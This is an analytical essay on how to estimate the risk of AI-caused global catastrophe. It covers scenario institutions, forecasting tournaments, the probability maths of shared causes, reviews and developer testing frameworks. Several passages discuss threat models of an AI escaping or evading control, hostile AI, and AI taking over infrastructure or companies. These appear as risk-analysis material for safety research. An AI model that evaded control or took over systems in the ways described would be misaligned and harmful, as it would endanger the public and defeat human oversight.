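A fault tree leaves out any failure that nobody thought to list. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. To make the list of failures longer, it proposes institutions whose job is to think of more disasters in the third group.

Writers would produce a detailed story of a disaster. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often such a disaster might happen and what it would cost. The organisers would publish the story with a revised estimate of the total risk, then commission another story. The US Treasury already works similarly on terrorism, sending insurers an imaginary attack, described down to the wind direction, and asking how much they would lose.

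The result is an expected loss:

expected loss per year = sum over all scenarios of (events per year × average loss per event)

Suppose the underwriters expect a particular blackout once every 200 years, at a cost of $500 billion. That adds $2.5 billion to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who relied on past disasters might have only a 20 percent chance of thinking of this blackout, and would therefore underestimate the yearly loss by $2 billion on average.

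Carpenter and colleagues insist on keeping the writers and the underwriters separate, because a writer who has spent weeks on a story may come to find it convincing, while an underwriter reading it for the first time can judge it extremely unlikely. The process could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

Their mathematics does not show that the estimates would be accurate, though. It measures the ordinary analyst's error against the underwriters' figures and assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. No such disaster has happened, so the underwriters' estimates can't be checked against one, and if they all overrate the same familiar scenario, further rounds might never correct them. The model also deliberately leaves out slow changes, including waste heat and much of Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe.

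*Dark Speculation* lists disrupted infrastructure, failures of energy systems and military escalation as separate classes of disaster. Its method could therefore be used to estimate the risk from several indirect routes separately, but Carpenter and colleagues do not do this for any of them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also uses scenarios but does not quantify them. It traces six risks from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. In its cyber example, the hazard is a model with offensive skills, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. Tracing the chain shows where someone could intervene, for example by limiting the model's skills or strengthening the grid.

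The chains of events for indirect routes are much less detailed. In the chain for war between states, almost anything could be the triggering event. The environmental chain covers emissions from data centres but leaves out an AI that changes the atmosphere on a large scale. For a sudden loss of control, the paper borrows a fictional story about bioweapons and drones, and notes that people who argue that this danger is real rarely spell out the physical steps.

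### Forecasts

Forecasters can use any evidence and do not have to show how they combined it, so they can estimate the risk even when nobody can supply the probabilities a fault tree needs.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) collects several of the best-known estimates. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. Risk researchers surveyed in 2008 put the chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes at 19 percent. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

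The wording of the question affected the answers more than it should have. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave a median probability of 5 percent when asked about AI causing such an outcome, while others gave 10 percent when asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first.

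In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, almost the same threshold as the one needed here. The tournament compared the forecasts of specialists in each risk with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting political and economic events.

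| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 50. That fits the view that a nuclear war would leave survivors and then be over, whereas a hostile AI might keep going. (These ratios are rough, because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.)

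None of these forecasts separates indirect routes from the total. The tournament asked about AI and nuclear weapons separately, so a nuclear war started by an AI could count under either. Subtracting one estimate from another therefore doesn't give the risk of an AI using a power grid, a false warning or the climate to cause a catastrophe.

The forecasts are also several years old, and AI has advanced faster than the tournament's participants expected. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner than the superforecasters did. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments would believe a false warning or how long a country could manage without its electrical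 transformers.

### A rate and a degree of belief

Natural hazards leave a record. By dating ash layers and counting super-eruptions, geologists estimate that one occurs about every 17,000 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a broader calculation, based on how long the human genus has survived, that puts the chance of extinction from all natural causes below one in 870,000 a year, or less than about one in 8,700 a century.

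Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI is nearly 900 times the figure for natural risk, but the two numbers describe different things. The natural figure is an upper limit inferred from a long record, so anyone who accepts the record and the method should get a similar answer. Ord's figure is his degree of belief given what he knew in 2020, and he offered it as a guide to the right order of magnitude. Other well-informed people can hold very different beliefs without having miscalculated.

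Estimates of how often an eruption as large as Toba's occurs range from once every 60,000 years to once every six million years. Geologists can count past eruptions, but they have no record of how one that large affects an industrial civilisation. A forecast of deaths from a super-eruption therefore combines a measured rate with a judgment about how farming, trade and government would respond.

For AI, both parts are judgments. There is also no reason to expect a steady rate, because the systems change every few months and people respond to warnings about them. A frightening forecast might even lead people to prevent the disaster it describes, whereas forecasting a volcanic eruption doesn't change whether it happens.

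Analysts have less evidence about the risk from superintelligence than physicists had when they worried that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. The physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been producing far more energetic collisions for billions of years, but there is no comparable natural record for superintelligence. Even with that evidence, published estimates of the risk from one collider ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 million.

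ÓhÉigeartaigh says the probability of extinction is hard to estimate reliably because some events are extremely rare, some developments have no precedent, and some risks interact. All three problems would affect an estimate of the chance that an AI triggers a super-eruption in a world already at war.

### Four conditions and one cause

Interaction can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose that a route to catastrophe needs four conditions, each with a 30 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is:

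0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.8%

Now suppose that the four conditions share a cause. Perhaps power companies, telephone networks, emergency services and fuel suppliers might all come to rely on the same AI model. There is a 20 percent chance that they do. If so, each condition has a 90 percent chance, and if not, each has a 15 percent chance. Taken alone, every condition is exactly as likely as before:

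0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%

But the chance of all four has risen sixteenfold:

0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.15⁴ = 13%

An expert asked only about telephone networks would correctly say 30 percent in both cases. The cases differ in how likely each failure is once the earlier ones have happened. With the shared cause, these probabilities are 30, 60, 83 and 89 percent, because each failure makes it more likely that the common AI model is at fault. Multiplying them gives 13 percent again. Treating the conditions as independent means using 30 percent at every step.

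By the same calculation, if governments made sure that the four services never relied on the same model, each condition would have a 15 percent chance and the chance of all four would fall to 0.05 percent. Halving the chance of each failure in this way would cut the total risk by a factor of about 260.

Dependence between conditions can also reduce the risk. An AI that blacked out a country might shut down the data centres it ran on, and a large early attack would alert other countries. Two conditions that each had a 30 percent chance would both hold 9 percent of the time if they were independent, but only 4.5 percent of the time if the first halved the chance of the second. An analyst has to work out whether the conditions make each other more or less likely.

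### Adding routes, including unknown ones

Any one route could cause a catastrophe, so each extra route raises the total risk. How much it rises depends on whether the routes share a cause. In the middle column below, the conditions on each route share a cause, but each route has a different one. In the last column, a single cause affects every condition on every route.

| Number of routes | All conditions independent (0.8% per route) | A separate common cause for each route (13% per route) | One common cause for all routes (13% per route) |
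|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 4% | 51% | 20% |
| 10 | 8% | 76% | 20% |
| 20 | 15% | 94% | 21% |

A common cause within a route makes that route more likely to succeed, but a common cause across routes lowers the total risk because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. In the last column, nearly all the risk comes from the 20 percent chance that the common cause exists, so adding more routes barely changes the total. A long list of scenarios is therefore poor evidence of a high total risk if they all depend on the same thing, such as an AI that wants to kill people and can escape control.

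An allowance for unknown routes can outweigh the estimates for all the known ones. Suppose two analysts agree that five independent routes carry a total risk of 4 percent. One adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by some route nobody has thought of and gets a total of about 5 percent. The other gives more weight to the argument that a superintelligence would use unforeseeable means, puts that chance at 20 percent and gets about 23 percent. Their estimates for volcanoes, grids and warning systems are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the allowance for unknown routes.

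Leaving out an allowance for unlisted routes would be wrong, because that treats their probability as zero. But reporting only the final figure hides how much of it came from evidence about particular routes. Reporting the total both with and without the allowance would be more informative.

### How three reviews judge the evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that researchers can already study several mechanisms by which AI might do harm, but the link between those mechanisms and extinction remains uncertain. They distinguish what people have observed, what they can plausibly extrapolate, and existential outcomes, which are furthest from the evidence.

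They give no probability of their own. Instead, they show how to divide one up:

chance of an existential outcome = (chance of catastrophe × chance that it becomes existential) + chance of reaching such an outcome without a catastrophe

The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety only by how often people would recover. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, with 8 points from recoverable disasters and 2 from unrecoverable ones. The recovery rate is then 80 percent. If better safeguards prevented three quarters of the recoverable disasters, the recovery rate would drop to 50 percent, even though the world would be safer, with the chance of a catastrophe down to 4 percent and the existential risk still at 2 percent.

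They would rather researchers measured narrower things, such as how often people notice dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. If operators noticed 80 percent of intrusions in time and stopped 90 percent of those, 28 percent would still get through. An exercise on a real power grid could produce such figures, though they would apply only to similar attacks and grids.

The broadest assessment of advanced AI comes from a large international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition, in January 2025, recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Sienicki and Sienicki cite the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when they say that progress has been uneven and that success in one setting does not establish reliability in another. They also cite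 it among assessments that treat cyber capability and society's ability to withstand attacks as important to evaluate. That supports more work on the infrastructure route but does not show how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

ÓhÉigeartaigh is more willing to compare routes. He thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave people much less able to deal with other threats. He includes military escalation among the ways AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, but links extinction most directly to losing control of a highly capable AI. He expects some disasters to set off or coincide with others, but calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined.

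The reviews therefore give more support to indirect routes to global catastrophe than to indirect routes to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh's confidence about natural hazards does not apply to hazards deliberately timed by an AI, because the geological record contains no such events.

### What developers have to test

Developers test for catastrophic risk indirectly, by checking whether a model has abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling*, leading developers broadly agree on testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for advanced cyberattacks and for advanced autonomous behaviour.

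Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess the risks of those same weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, and the code suggests considering major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, among others. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, but it defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, which would exclude harm that builds up over many years.

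OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It committed to tracking cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. The April 2025 revision set criteria for adding a risk to the tracked list, including that the risk must be measurable and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Those criteria help keep the list manageable, but they favour dangers that someone can already test for.

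| Route | Closest tests under these frameworks | What those tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Eruptions and earthquakes | None specific to the route | Whether a model can find or disturb a volcano or fault close to failure |
| Weather and asteroids | None specific to the route | Whether a model can steer a physical system over time |
| Gases, aerosols and waste heat | None specific to the route | Whether a model could run or take over the industry required |
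| Nuclear war | Manipulation, and help with nuclear weapons | Misread sensors, and bad advice given in good faith |
| Power grids, dams and reactors | Cyber offence | How long the damage lasts and whether staff can repair it |
| Small failures that add up | Few, mainly of individual failures | The combined effect of many systems over many years |

The gaps in the first three rows probably matter least. A developer's tests can show what a model would try to do and what it could gain access to, and existing tests of autonomy, hacking and manipulation already cover much of that. An AI trying to take over a drilling company would need the same skills as one trying to take over a bank. The rest of the chain depends on how rock, air and orbiting objects behave, which a developer cannot test by questioning a model.

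Other people also watch those systems. Geologists monitor Yellowstone, the AGAGE stations measure trace gases and astronomers track asteroids. They can notice a change without knowing that an AI caused it, but only if they have instruments in the right places, and most volcanoes have very few.

The gap in the nuclear row matters more. Academic researchers have tested models in simulated crises and found that a deadline or a change of language can reverse a model's advice. But testing a model before its release cannot show how it will behave inside a particular country's command system, with that country's data, instructions and officers. The armed forces that install it would have to test that themselves, and outsiders would rarely see the results.

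Small failures that add up are the hardest to monitor because the danger depends on how many companies adopt the same model and whether they keep staff who can manage without it. A developer cannot know either before release. A regulator that collected data on how long those companies take to recover from failures would be better able to see the danger growing.
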